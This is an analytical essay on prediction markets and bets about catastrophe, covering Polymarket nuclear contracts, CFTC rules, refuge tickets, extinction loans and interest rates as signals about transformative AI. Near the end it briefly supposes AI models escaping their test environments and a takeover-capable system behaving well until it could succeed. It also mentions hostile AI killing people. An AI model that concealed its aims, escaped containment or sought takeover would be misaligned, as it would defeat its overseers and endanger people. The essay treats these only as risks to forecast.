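Two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, attacked the project on 28 July 2003, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day. The senators thought it immoral to let people profit from atrocities, worried that terrorists could bet on their own attacks, and doubted that the prices would be useful. A possible bet on the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat made the project harder to defend. Congress had also moved that year to scale back another DARPA project, which Looney describes as a plan to scan commercial databases on millions of Americans. According to SourceWatch's *Policy Analysis Market*, Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy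 defence secretary, said of DARPA that "maybe they got too imaginative".

Hanson replied, in Nextgov's *DOD's misguided bet on the future* (2003), that the project was meant to forecast broad developments, such as a country's economic or military growth and its effect on American casualties. In Nextgov's *Is there a future for futures trading?* (2004), he argued that traders have a reason to be honest because they make money by it, while officials know what their bosses want to hear. This is a good answer to the charge of uselessness, and it resembles Surowiecki's point about Thiokol. Nextgov also reports that the University of Iowa's election market had beaten the polls 76% of the time. But elections happen often and traders can learn from polls, so this success is only weak evidence that markets can forecast terrorism.

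The moral objection is weaker against contracts on national death totals than against a bet on one person's murder. Life insurers and pandemic bond investors also make or lose money depending on how many people die, and few people want to ban life insurance or pandemic bonds.

### A 22% chance of a nuclear detonation

Private exchanges have since listed contracts similar to those that embarrassed the Pentagon. Polymarket, where people trade with cryptocurrency, has several times offered a contract on whether a nuclear weapon would go off before a given date. The prices below come from AlienWP and HODL FM, and the volumes come from HODL FM.

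| Year of the contract | Reported price | Trading volume |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | up to 19% | nearly $700,000 |
| 2025 | about 12% | over $1.7 million |
| 2026 | 22% | over $838,000 across three deadlines |

In early March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, Polymarket advertised the 22% figure on social media. After an outcry it deleted the post and took down the contract. The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash* (2026) reports critics' warnings that people with secret information could profit from such bets. A month later Polymarket withdrew a market on American pilots shot down in Iran and apologized for it, according to Rogelberg's *Polymarket apologizes after letting users bet on downed U.S. pilots in Iran* (2026).

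Nuclear tests and accidental explosions also counted under the contract's terms, which Struct reproduces, so the 22% was not an estimate of the chance of nuclear war. North Korea tested nuclear weapons in five of the 27 years from 1999 to 2025, or 19% of them, and there were no other nuclear explosions. North Korea has not tested one since 2017, so 22% still looks high, but not absurd. The earlier contracts don't prove that traders overestimated the risk either. If the earlier contracts' 19% and 12% were the correct chances, there was a 71% chance that both years would pass without an explosion.

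Few people had set the price, either. Struct counts 365 traders and $139,000 of trading in the contract that ran to the end of 2026. By comparison, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, reports in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) that exchanges registered with it handled over $25 billion of event contracts in 2025.

### Why nobody corrects a small price

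Even a well-informed trader may have no reason to correct a price that is too high. Suppose a contract trades at 1 cent and pays $1 if some event happens within ten years. A trader who knows that the event is impossible can sell the contract, but she has to lock up 99 cents as security for ten years to earn 1 cent, or about 0.1% a year. In government bonds at 4% a year, her 99 cents would grow to about $1.47.

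A buyer also gives up interest, but on a much smaller sum. The table is calculated for a real chance of 1%, safe bonds that pay 4% a year, and traders who care only about average returns.

| Time until the contract settles | Worth buying below | Worth selling above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.0 cents | 1.3 cents |
| 1 year | 1.0 cents | 4.8 cents |
| 3 years | 0.9 cents | 12.0 cents |
| 10 years | 0.7 cents | 33.1 cents |

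When the price is between the two figures, someone who knows the real chance does better by not trading. A ten-year contract could therefore trade at 30 cents when the real chance is 1%, and no one would have a reason to sell it and hold the position until it expires. A seller can take her profit early if the price falls, but she can't count on that.

Prices are therefore more likely to be too high than too low. If a contract trades at 0.1 cents, a trader who thinks the chance is 1% can buy it for almost nothing. A very low price is fairly good evidence that traders see little danger, provided that winners could collect their money and still use it. It is doubtful that they could after a nuclear war, and they could not after human extinction.

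An exchange can solve much of this problem by paying interest on the money it holds, as Kalshi, a large exchange registered with the CFTC, began to do in 2024. Fees and rounding are smaller obstacles. A fee of a tenth of a cent takes a tenth of the profit from selling a contract at 1 cent. If an exchange quotes prices only in whole cents, its prices can't distinguish a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in a million chance.

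Doubts about settlement matter more. If an event has a 0.1% chance of happening and the exchange has a 1% chance of settling the contract wrongly, a contract that pays $1 is worth about 1.1 cents, and nearly all of that comes from the chance of a mistake. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) describes a dispute over a contract that required a "permanent" peace when the two sides had signed only an interim agreement. Traders might argue for weeks over whether a reported nuclear explosion was a real detonation or a dirty bomb, which the contract's terms excluded.

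### Long shots

Buyers also tend to overpay for unlikely outcomes. Racegoers have long lost a larger share of their money on outsiders than on favourites, probably because they overestimate small chances or enjoy the prospect of a big win. In 2025, the economists Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan found the same bias on Kalshi, where people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost more than half their money. If buyers lose that much on 5-cent contracts, the events they bet on happen less than 2.5% of the time.

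This evidence comes mostly from events like sports, elections and the weather, which are numerous enough to check. Prices on disasters are much harder to check. With 100 unrelated contracts priced at 2 cents, the chance that none pays out is 13% if the prices are right and 37% if the real probability of each event is only 1%. So even 100 contracts wouldn't be enough to tell whether the prices were double what they should be, and Polymarket has offered only a handful on nuclear weapons.

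People who bet heavily on long shots normally lose, but *Prediction Market Odds* (Francis, 2026) reports that large bets on unlikely military events on Polymarket won 52% of the time. This suggests that some of the bettors had secret information. However, the evidence is less conclusive than it seems, because one surprise attack can produce many winning bets at once.

### Traders with secret information

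Overton (2026) found in *Why did Polymarket trading surge an hour before the Iran war started?* that bets on war with Iran surged about an hour before American and Israeli strikes began. Some of the accounts that profited were newly created. Some of these traders may just have been watching the news closely. A case from April 2026 looks worse, because the CFTC charged an American serviceman with using confidential information about a military operation to bet on the fate of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

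On a narrow reading of Hayek, this kind of insider trading shows the price system working well, because the price reveals to the public what someone in a barracks knows. But it also reveals this to the enemy, which is Landymore's (2026) objection in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*. An hour's notice helps an air defence crew far more than it helps a family that isn't watching Polymarket.

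The CFTC makes a related objection that foreign spies might target people with security clearances to get information they can trade on. It also says that contracts on war and terrorism have very little informational value, because the law bars those who know most from trading. These two claims are hard to reconcile. The best defence of the CFTC's position is that prices are uninformative for months and then reveal a secret just before an attack, which would make them of little use for planning but still dangerous to soldiers.

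The CFTC would prefer that people who know of a plot tell the authorities, which is plainly right when the authorities will listen. But the engineers at Thiokol did speak up, and their managers overruled them.

### Rewards for harm, and decoys

A contract that pays out if a disaster happens gives anyone who can cause it a financial reason to do so. Ordinary financial markets have created the same incentive. In 2017 a man bought options that would pay him if shares in the German football club Borussia Dortmund fell, then bombed the team's bus, injuring a player and a policeman.

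Banning event contracts wouldn't remove the temptation to profit from an attack, since a terrorist can already bet against airlines or insurers in far bigger markets. The 9/11 Commission investigated suspicious trades in airline options before the attacks and found innocent explanations. Limits on stakes would help, as hardly anyone would organize a bombing to win $100. The danger seems greatest where one person can easily cause the event, as with the murder of an unguarded politician. It is smallest for nuclear weapons, because a few thousand dollars from Polymarket would matter little to the few people who could set one off.

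Attackers might also trade to mislead. The CFTC describes a scenario in which they buy "no" contracts to make an attack on a particular place look unlikely. With Hanson's automated dealer and b = $100, cutting the price of a "yes" contract from 10% to 1% would cost them only $230, all of which they would lose when the attack happened.

Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested manipulation in a laboratory market in 2006. They gave some traders an incentive to push the price up, and found that the price stayed just as accurate because other traders allowed for the bias. The result is reassuring for markets on elections, but it depends on other traders having information of their own, and before a secret attack perhaps only the attackers have any.

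Tampering with the evidence that settles a contract can be easier than manipulating its price. In November 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, discovered an unauthorized edit to its map of the war in Ukraine. Polymarket had been using the map to settle bets on which towns Russia had captured.

### What American law allows

In 2010, Congress gave the CFTC power to block event contracts involving terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. A 2011 CFTC regulation barred exchanges from listing such contracts. The agency proposed in 2024 to strengthen this into a categorical ban, but withdrew the proposal in February 2026 (Gayed 2026, *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*).

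On 4 December 2026, the CFTC approved a new rule that takes effect 60 days after official publication. The rule contains no automatic ban, but the agency expects to reject contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war in the "overwhelming majority of cases", according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026). Each review lasts up to 90 days unless the exchange agrees to an extension. If the CFTC issues no order by the end of the review, the contract may stay listed.

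These rules apply to registered exchanges such as Kalshi. Polymarket ran its nuclear contracts on its international exchange, outside the CFTC's system, and took them down because of the outcry. American traders who use secret information on that exchange can still face charges, as the Maduro case shows.

Under the CFTC's June proposal, a contract "involves" war only if an act of war determines how it settles. In the proposal's examples, a bet on whether Iran starts a conflict in the Strait of Hormuz involves war, but a bet on how much oil passes through the strait does not, even though fighting would affect both. The proposal also covers vaguely worded contracts that an act of war could settle. By that standard, Polymarket's nuclear contract would count as involving war, because an attack was one of the events that could trigger a payout. A contract on nuclear tests alone might not count.

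The CFTC is more lenient about crime than about terrorism or war. Its June proposal would generally accept contracts on an area's overall crime rate, because they can help insurers and give nobody much reason to commit a particular crime. The same reasoning would support contracts on the yearly number of deaths from terrorism across a region, which is close to what Hanson said the Policy Analysis Market was for, but the proposal makes no such exception for terrorism or war.

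Exchanges can still offer contracts on oil shipments, oil prices and airport security rules, and these should carry some information about the danger of war. It is much harder to think of a harmless substitute for a contract on a nuclear attack.

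## Bets on human extinction: refuge tickets and loans repaid if the world survives

A contract on a nuclear explosion has many faults, but most of its holders would probably survive to collect. A contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out is worth nothing to its holder, who would not be alive to collect, so its price would stay near zero even if extinction were imminent.

Paying an expert for an accurate forecast runs into the same problem. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a company that asks an adviser how likely it is to go bankrupt next quarter. If the company pays her only after the quarter ends, her best answer is zero, because she gets paid only if the company survives, in which case zero is the most accurate forecast.

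Several people have proposed ways around this. Their proposals all have the money change hands while people are still alive, but this also changes what the price measures.

### Tickets to a shelter

Robin Hanson, who helped design the Pentagon's prediction market, suggested in *Refuge Markets* that people trade places in a shelter, which stay valuable until just before the end. He imagined a mine with years of food and power, housing forty hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs. The owners would auction the amateurs' places years ahead, as tickets for particular dates. The hunter-gatherers are there because, as *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (Hanson 2007) explains, a hundred survivors couldn't run an industrial society and might have to start again from hunting and gathering.

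The price of a refuge ticket also depends on interest rates, people's wealth and the local economy. To remove these influences, Hanson would give each refuge a matching resort, which offers the same spartan life without the protection. *Compare Refuge, Resort* suggests a cheap hotel near an airport with a refuge dug beneath it. The number of resort tickets it takes to buy one refuge ticket is then the disaster indicator. If ticket holders care only about averages,

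refuge price ÷ resort price = 1 + (p × s × L) ÷ V

Here p is the chance of a disaster during the stay, s is how much the refuge raises the chance of surviving it, L is the dollar value the ticket holder places on survival, and V is the value of an ordinary stay. Suppose an ordinary week's stay is worth $500, the refuge raises the chance of survival by 50 percentage points, and the ticket holder values survival at $5 million.

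| Chance of disaster that week | Resort ticket | Refuge ticket | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $500 | $525 | 1.05 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $500 | $750 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $500 | $3,000 | 6 |

Hanson would also sell tickets that are valid only if a government adopts some policy, such as a geoengineering programme to cool the climate. Suppose the programme has a 40% chance of going ahead, and the weekly chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 with it and 1 in 100,000 without it. A resort ticket valid only with the programme costs 0.4 × $500 = $200, and the matching refuge ticket costs 0.4 × $750 = $300. The ratio is still 1.5, because the 40% cancels out. For tickets valid only without the programme, the ratio is 1.05. People therefore pay 50% extra for refuge with the programme and 5% extra without it. This tenfold difference shows that traders associate the programme with ten times the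 danger, though, as with the troop withdrawal, it may not be the cause.

The chance of disaster itself is much harder to infer from the ratio, because nobody knows L. Some people might not pay much to survive into a ruined world. If buyers value such a life at $500,000 instead of $5 million, a ratio of 1.5 means a weekly chance of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000.

Hanson says ticket sales wouldn't pay for the whole scheme, so somebody would have to subsidize it. He puts the cost of a shelter for 36 people, with supplies for four years, at $2 million. A government could easily afford that, and the shelter might save humanity even if nobody learned anything from the ticket prices.

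### Tickets that nobody honours

A commenter on *Refuge Markets* objected that if the United States and Russia were about to break off relations, those in power would confiscate the tickets, and judges might not enforce the contracts. Hanson's own work on social collapse supports the objection. He points out that a judge who would normally refuse a bribe may take one when his life is at stake. A refuge beneath an airport hotel is neither isolated nor secret, and Hanson says refuges may need to be isolated, secret or well defended to keep looters out.

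Hanson replies that the tickets need only a substantial chance of being honoured. If refuges would turn away half the ticket holders whatever the policy, the extra price of safety halves both with and without the geoengineering programme, so one is still ten times the other. The comparison fails only if the policy affects whether refuges honour their tickets. Suppose that under one policy the weekly chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 and refuges would honour 80% of tickets, while under another the chance is 2 in 10,000 and they would honour 20%. With the other numbers unchanged, people pay an extra $200 for safety under the first policy and only $100 under the second, so the second looks safer even though it is twice as dangerous. A policy that prevents small wars at the risk of a very large one could plausibly have this effect.

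Some disasters would kill people inside the refuge too, making s zero, so a refuge ticket would cost the same as a resort ticket however likely the disaster was. Fox adds in *Bets on an Extreme Future* that ticket holders need enough warning to reach the refuge. Hostile AI may well be a disaster that refuges can't protect against. People in some shelters might survive an AI that released a virus and then ignored humanity, but an AI that set out to kill everyone could presumably find a refuge that sells tickets. If AI replaced pandemics as the main danger, the price ratio could fall while the risk of extinction rose.

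### Paying the pessimist first

*Betting on bad futures* describes a simpler solution, in which the optimist pays the pessimist at the start. If the world doesn't end, the pessimist returns the money with interest and a penalty for being wrong.

In early 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who expects AI to destroy humanity. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan writes in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* that the world has not ended if biological humans remain on the Earth's surface.

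In a larger bet in 2024, Vasco Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt development of the most powerful AI. Greg Colbourn, who supports the group, promised to pay back €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. Grilo put the yearly risk of extinction at about one in ten million, while Colbourn thought there was about an even chance that he would never have to pay.

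To see what such a bet implies, suppose the optimist pays $1 now and receives $R after T years if humanity survives. If the chance of extinction is p, he receives (1 − p)R on average. Let r be the yearly interest, after inflation, that he would want for waiting if survival were certain. He breaks even when (1 − p)R = (1 + r)^T, which gives

p = 1 − (1 + r)^T / R

If both sides have the same r, the bet suits an optimist whose estimate of extinction risk is below p and a pessimist whose estimate is above it. The bet between Yudkowsky and Caplan and the one between Colbourn and Grilo both have R = 2, but T is about 13 years for the first and about 3.67 years for the second.

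| Real interest rate (r) | Break-even chance, Yudkowsky and Caplan | Break-even chance, Colbourn and Grilo |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 39% |

These are thresholds, so they don't show anyone's actual estimate. At 2% interest, the 2017 bet is worth taking for a pessimist who puts the chance of extinction at 36% or at 99%. The thresholds also depend heavily on the interest rate, because the bet runs for 13 years. Caplan regards the wager mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, because at that rate he could have doubled his money without the bet.

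A third bet has a shorter term. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports paying Colbourn $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 1 January 2030. Caplan is delighted to double his money in under four years instead of nearly thirteen. But he notes that AI has advanced faster than most people expected, so pessimists should be keener on the bet than they were in 2017.

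### Why a bank may offer a better bet

Extinction would also cancel bank loans. A pessimist who can borrow $100 at 4% above inflation would owe $167 after 13 years, so she would do better to borrow from a bank than to promise Caplan $200. Her estimate of the chance of extinction doesn't affect this comparison, just as it doesn't affect the one between shares and bonds. In 2007 Yudkowsky proposed a market in which believers in an early and a late apocalypse would pay each other in gold, but Hanson persuaded him that it would only reproduce interest rates, which are in effect the same loan bet made by a whole society.

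So a person may take the bet simply because they lack other lenders. Colbourn was borrowing from Grilo at about 21% a year after inflation. He had no steady income and couldn't get a bank loan, though he could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%. He also wanted publicity for his concern about AI, and thought that money given to PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than twice as much in 2028. That last belief would be reason enough to take the loan even if extinction were impossible.

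Default risk muddies the reading further. If the lender expects to get back only a fraction d of what the borrower owes in a world that survives, the break-even chance becomes

p = 1 − (1 + r)^T / (dR)

Grilo expected about 90% of the benefit to materialize, which at 5% interest lowers the break-even chance from 40% to 34%. An expectation of only 60% would have lowered it to roughly zero. Collateral would protect the lender, but a pessimist who has to lock up €20,000 to borrow €10,000 has less money to spend before extinction. Without collateral, someone who truly expects extinction has little reason to save for the repayment.

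Caplan says he has never met a pessimist who claims to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last years, and thinks they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. This is a fair challenge to anyone who is nearly certain of doom, but a much weaker one to someone who thinks doom is only quite likely. Suppose a woman who spends $50,000 a year sees a 30% chance of extinction within four years, and so a 70% chance that she will have to repay any loan. She can borrow now and repay 20% more than she borrowed, spread over the ten years after those four. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much, a $20,000 loan leaves her slightly better off on average, but a $100,000 loan leaves her worse off.

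### Bets about AI that both sides can collect

Other bettors have wagered on how much AI will change the economy rather than on extinction. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a bet that pays Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, $5,000 if the world economy changes dramatically, for better or worse, by the end of 2044.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a larger bet. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others have staked $60,000 that real US output per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho have staked $240,000 that it won't. At these odds, both sides break even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%. If the boom would make everyone so rich that a dollar was worth only half as much to them, the break-even chance rises to 33%.

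Both sides of the growth bet can hope to collect, and the stakes are large enough to justify some thought. But the bet is a poor measure of how dangerous people think AI is. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone before it speeds up growth should refuse to bet on fast growth, even though she expects AI to become more powerful than MacAskill's opponents expect.

### Armstrong's asymmetry

Stuart Armstrong, who has worked on AI safety and catastrophic risk, argues in *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* that the main difficulty, even if winners could collect, is that people who overestimate the risk gradually lose their money while people who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster happens. ("Futarchy" is Hanson's proposal to let prediction markets choose policies.) With refuge tickets, people who underestimate the risk may not lose even when the disaster happens, unless the refuges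 honour the tickets and people outside fare worse.

Someone who is exactly right about the risk can also lose money for years, like the fund in the earlier example that insured against a mortgage crash. In a loan bet, the pessimist receives money first and repays it later, but optimists still end up richer in every world where anyone survives. That result is appropriate if the danger is negligible, but it would be the same if the danger were 1% a year.

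Armstrong therefore suggests markets in near misses, such as large asteroids that pass between the Earth and the Moon, conventional wars involving nuclear powers, and accidents with nuclear materials or in biology laboratories. These events recur and people survive them, so overly optimistic traders would lose money as often as overly pessimistic ones.

### From near misses to the final event

The proposal works best for asteroids. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so a circle of that radius has about 3,600 times the area of the Earth's disc. If asteroids arrive from random directions, about one in 3,600 of those that pass within the Moon's distance will hit the Earth, or slightly more because the Earth's gravity pulls them in. A market that correctly predicted the number of near misses would therefore give a good estimate of the number of hits.

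For wars and plagues the link is much less certain. Hanson points out that the severity of many disasters seems to follow a power law, in which the chance that an event exceeds severity s is

P(S > s) = k × s^(−α)

A small α means that huge disasters are not much rarer than small ones. Hanson cites estimates of 0.41 for deaths in wars and 1.4 for deaths in terrorist attacks. By these estimates, wars that kill a thousand times as many people are only 17 times rarer, while terrorist attacks that do so are about 16,000 times rarer. Small wars are therefore a more worrying sign than small terrorist attacks.

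But even a perfect forecast of ordinary wars would leave the chance of extinction very uncertain. If the strength of the disaster alone decides who dies, Hanson's figures for wars imply about a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a war that kills everybody. If people differ greatly in their ability to survive, the chance of a war that leaves fewer than a hundred people, which he assumes is too few to recover, is about 1 in 500,000. Both projections fit the same record of smaller wars. Some policies also change the chances of small and large disasters in opposite ways. Hanson's example is that letting countries have nuclear weapons may discourage small wars and encourage large ones, so a government that followed a market on small wars might make the worst outcome more likely.

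An exchange could also list contracts on AI incidents, such as how many times a year developers report that a model has escaped from its test environment. The count would depend on how many models are in use and how hard developers look for escapes, and developers may prefer to keep the number low. Auditors could reduce these problems. A harder problem is that a system capable of taking over might behave well until it was likely to succeed, so incidents could become rarer as the danger grew. These markets would probably be useful for forecasting ordinary accidents, and a sudden rise in the expected count would be a good reason to worry, but a fall would be only weak evidence that the danger had decreased.

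### Betting on what people will think later

Fox proposes that people bet on the odds that later bettors will accept, since those bettors will presumably know more. A contract might pay one cent for each percentage point of extinction risk that a panel of experts estimates in 2030. Traders could collect in 2030, long before anyone knew whether the panel was right.

The contract's price leaves out the risk of extinction before the panel meets. Suppose there is a 5% chance that humanity dies out before 2030, and that otherwise the panel will correctly put the remaining risk at 10%. The contract is worth 10 cents to people who can collect only if they survive, but the total risk is 14.5%. If the panel is wrong, traders profit by predicting its mistaken estimate.

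Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters without waiting for the outcome. The organizer randomly divides them into groups and rewards each group for how close its median forecast is to another group's, in the hope that separate groups will find the truth easiest to agree on. Ezra Karger and colleagues tested a version of this in 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online, who answered ten forecasting questions. Some received a flat fee, some earned more for being close to the real outcome, and some earned more for being close to the forecasts of a team of superforecasters. Lehmann reports that the third group was significantly more accurate than the flat-fee group. It was about as accurate as the group paid according to the outcome, spent as much time on the questions, and consulted as many sources.

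These results are encouraging, but the superforecasters' pay depended on real outcomes, and participants may have regarded their forecasts as nearly the truth, whereas no such team exists for extinction. Lehmann also describes a study by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues in which scoring people against a combined forecast improved accuracy on low-probability events about as much as scoring them against the outcome. That is closer to what extinction forecasts need, although researchers could still check whether those events happened.

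Knowledge that only one person holds is the hardest to reward this way. Lehmann gives the example of a game that pays two players for labelling a picture with the same word. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because her partner probably won't know the species. Similarly, an engineer who has seen alarming test results and privately puts a risk at 20% does better to report 5% if she expects everybody else to say 5%. She therefore has a reason to withhold the kind of knowledge that Hayek wanted prices to use.

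People can also learn to cheat. In a 2014 experiment by Alice Gao and colleagues, pairs of players earned money when their reports matched in certain ways. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid better, while people paid a flat fee were more truthful.

### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a way to reward private knowledge. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast the market closes with some small probability. The last few people get a flat fee, and the final forecast stands in for the truth when the organizer pays everyone else. If the previous forecast was q₀, a trader's was q and the final one is f, she receives a multiple of

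f × ln(q ÷ q₀) + (1 − f) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − q₀))

With a multiple of $100, a trader who raises the forecast from 10% to 20% earns about $8.50 if the market closes at 25% and loses $3.67 if it closes at 10%. If all traders repeat the previous forecast, they earn nothing.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty can be an equilibrium, meaning that no one gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The engineer can now report 20% and hope that later forecasters recognize that she knows something. But the proof assumes that everyone starts from the same beliefs and that each person's evidence is independent of everyone else's, given the truth. Yudkowsky and Caplan clearly don't start from the same beliefs, and most people who estimate the risk from AI have read the same few arguments. There is also no final outcome to reward a trader who resists a mistaken or dishonest crowd.

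Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, discuss the worry that traders would guess what average opinion expects average opinion to be, as John Maynard Keynes thought stock market investors did. They hope traders will take the question at face value, because the question is the only thing they all have in common. Their experiment found similar trading in self-resolving and ordinary markets, but had only six participants. A larger experiment by Ahlstrom-Vij, in *Self-resolving Information Markets*, found the two kinds almost equally accurate.

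In that larger experiment, people saw balls drawn from an urn and bet on the share that were black. Lehmann notes that very few passed a test on the rules, so they may not have realized that their market was unusual. In another experiment, with 78 people, the self-resolving markets did slightly worse than an ordinary one, and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions. Lehmann concludes that nobody should yet rely on this family of methods for policy. Even good results with urns wouldn't show that the methods work for human extinction, because each player in those experiments sees some of the balls, and forecasters have no comparable sample of extinctions.

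A forecasting tournament on existential risk shows how hard it is to interpret agreement among forecasters. The organizers asked superforecasters and experts to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100 and to predict one another's answers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that superforecasters in the top fifth at predicting others' answers put the risk at 0.4%, compared with 7% for those in the bottom fifth. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the people who best understood their opponents' arguments were the least worried. That may be right, but people tend to assume that others think as they do. If most participants gave low estimates, those with low estimates would therefore predict the others well without understanding them any better, and reciprocal scoring would pay them more whether or not they were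 right about extinction.

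## Long-term interest rates and the prospect of transformative AI

Caplan and Grilo each lent to one or two pessimists, whereas private investors held about $17 trillion of US government bonds at the start of 2023. That January, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that the interest rates on those bonds were evidence about the future of AI. They developed the argument that November in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

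Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. According to this argument, real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation, should rise if people expect it. People who expect it to make them rich have less reason to save, because money will matter less to them later. So do people who expect it to kill everyone, because they won't be around to spend their savings. Either way, there is less money to lend, so borrowers have to offer higher rates. Investors can observe real rates in the yields of inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices.

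At the end of 2022, the US 30-year real rate was 1.6%. The post concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" the idea that transformative AI would arrive within ten years.

### From saving to an interest rate

The argument rests on a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule. It has four symbols:

- r is the real interest rate per year.
- g is the yearly growth of consumption, meaning what people spend on themselves.
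- ρ (rho) is the rate at which people discount the future, either from impatience or because they may be dead.
- σ (sigma) measures how willing people are to shift spending from one year to another. If σ is low, they want to spend about the same every year.

Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth c^(−1/σ) to someone who spends c a year. With σ = 1, a person who spends twice as much values an extra dollar half as much. If she saves one more dollar, she gives up c^(−1/σ) now and gets 1 + r dollars next year, when she will be spending c(1 + g). She has no reason to change her plans when the loss equals the gain:

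c^(−1/σ) = (1 + r) × [c(1 + g)]^(−1/σ) ÷ (1 + ρ)

Her level of spending cancels out, which leaves

1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^(1/σ)

and when the rates are small this is roughly

r = ρ + g/σ

With ρ = 1% and σ = 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%. Chow and colleagues define the good version of transformative AI as one that raises world economic growth above 30% a year. If everybody were certain of 30% growth, the real rate would be 31%, but it had never exceeded 5% in the data they used.

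Extinction enters through ρ. If humanity has a chance d of dying out each year, next year's dollars are worth something only with probability 1 − d, so the right-hand side of the first equation shrinks by that factor. Solving for r again gives, for small d,

r = impatience + d + g/σ

So each percentage point of yearly extinction risk adds about one percentage point to the interest rate.

### What a 10% chance of extinction adds

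Suppose investors see a 10% chance that humanity dies out within ten years, with the same chance d each year. Then (1 − d)^10 = 0.9, so d is about 1.05%, and the ten-year rate rises by only about one percentage point. The table assumes the rate would otherwise be 2%.

| Chance of extinction before the bond matures | Rise in the ten-year rate | Rise in the 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 points | 0.03 points |
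| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.3 points | 0.8 points |
| 50% | 7.3 points | 2.4 points |

Real rates often move by a point for reasons that have nothing to do with extinction. During 2022 the US 30-year real rate rose from −0.4% to 1.6%, which Chow and colleagues put down to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. At the end of that year, the ten-year real rate was 1.6% in the United States and −0.2% in Britain. Human extinction would affect both countries equally, so it can't explain the gap. (Part of the explanation is that British bonds follow a price index that tends to run high.)

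Fear of a lesser disaster can also cancel out the effect of extinction fears on interest rates. Suppose investors see a 10% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a catastrophe that leaves survivors so poor that a dollar is worth twice as much to them. On average, a future dollar is then worth 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1 times its usual value, so the interest rate is the same as if investors saw no danger.

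The 31% figure is misleading for a similar reason, because it assumes that the boom is certain. If investors see a 10% chance of ten years of 30% growth, and expect 2% growth otherwise, the ten-year rate rises by about one percentage point, much less than a tenth of the 28-point rise that a certain boom would cause. People would be nearly 14 times richer after such a boom and would have little use for another dollar, so a bond that pays out then is worth almost as little to them as one that pays out after extinction. A 10% chance of either has about the same effect on the bond's price, so a rise in rates wouldn't show whether investors had a boom or extinction in mind.

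### The timelines that low rates seemed to rule out

The January post put several AI forecasts into a model of this kind. The main case used estimates by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, which implied a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043. It also assumed a 15% chance that transformative AI, if developed, would wipe out humanity.

| Chance of transformative AI | Predicted rise in the 30-year real rate |
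|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

When Chow and colleagues raised the chance that the AI would be fatal from 0% to 100%, the predicted interest rate in the main case rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

The effects in the first two rows are too small to test. Even with no prospect of transformative AI, the model predicts a 30-year rate of 2.8%, well above the actual 1.6%. Chow and colleagues reply that simple models are known to get the level wrong and that only the differences between predicted rates matter. But nobody can observe what the actual rate would have been without that prospect, which could easily have contributed half a point or a full point of the 1.6%.

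The last two rows are more persuasive, though they assume that the yearly chance of AI arriving stays the same after the stated date. A 50% chance by 2032 then becomes an 88% chance within 30 years. Someone who thinks AI will either arrive by 2032 or turn out to be much harder than expected should predict a smaller rise in the 30-year rate, about 2.4 points if the only danger is extinction. The ten-year rate is a better test of short timelines, because a 50% chance of extinction within ten years should add about seven points to it. It had not risen by anything close to that, so low rates were good evidence that investors as a group did not expect transformative AI by the early 2030s, but very weak evidence about whether they saw a 10% chance of it.

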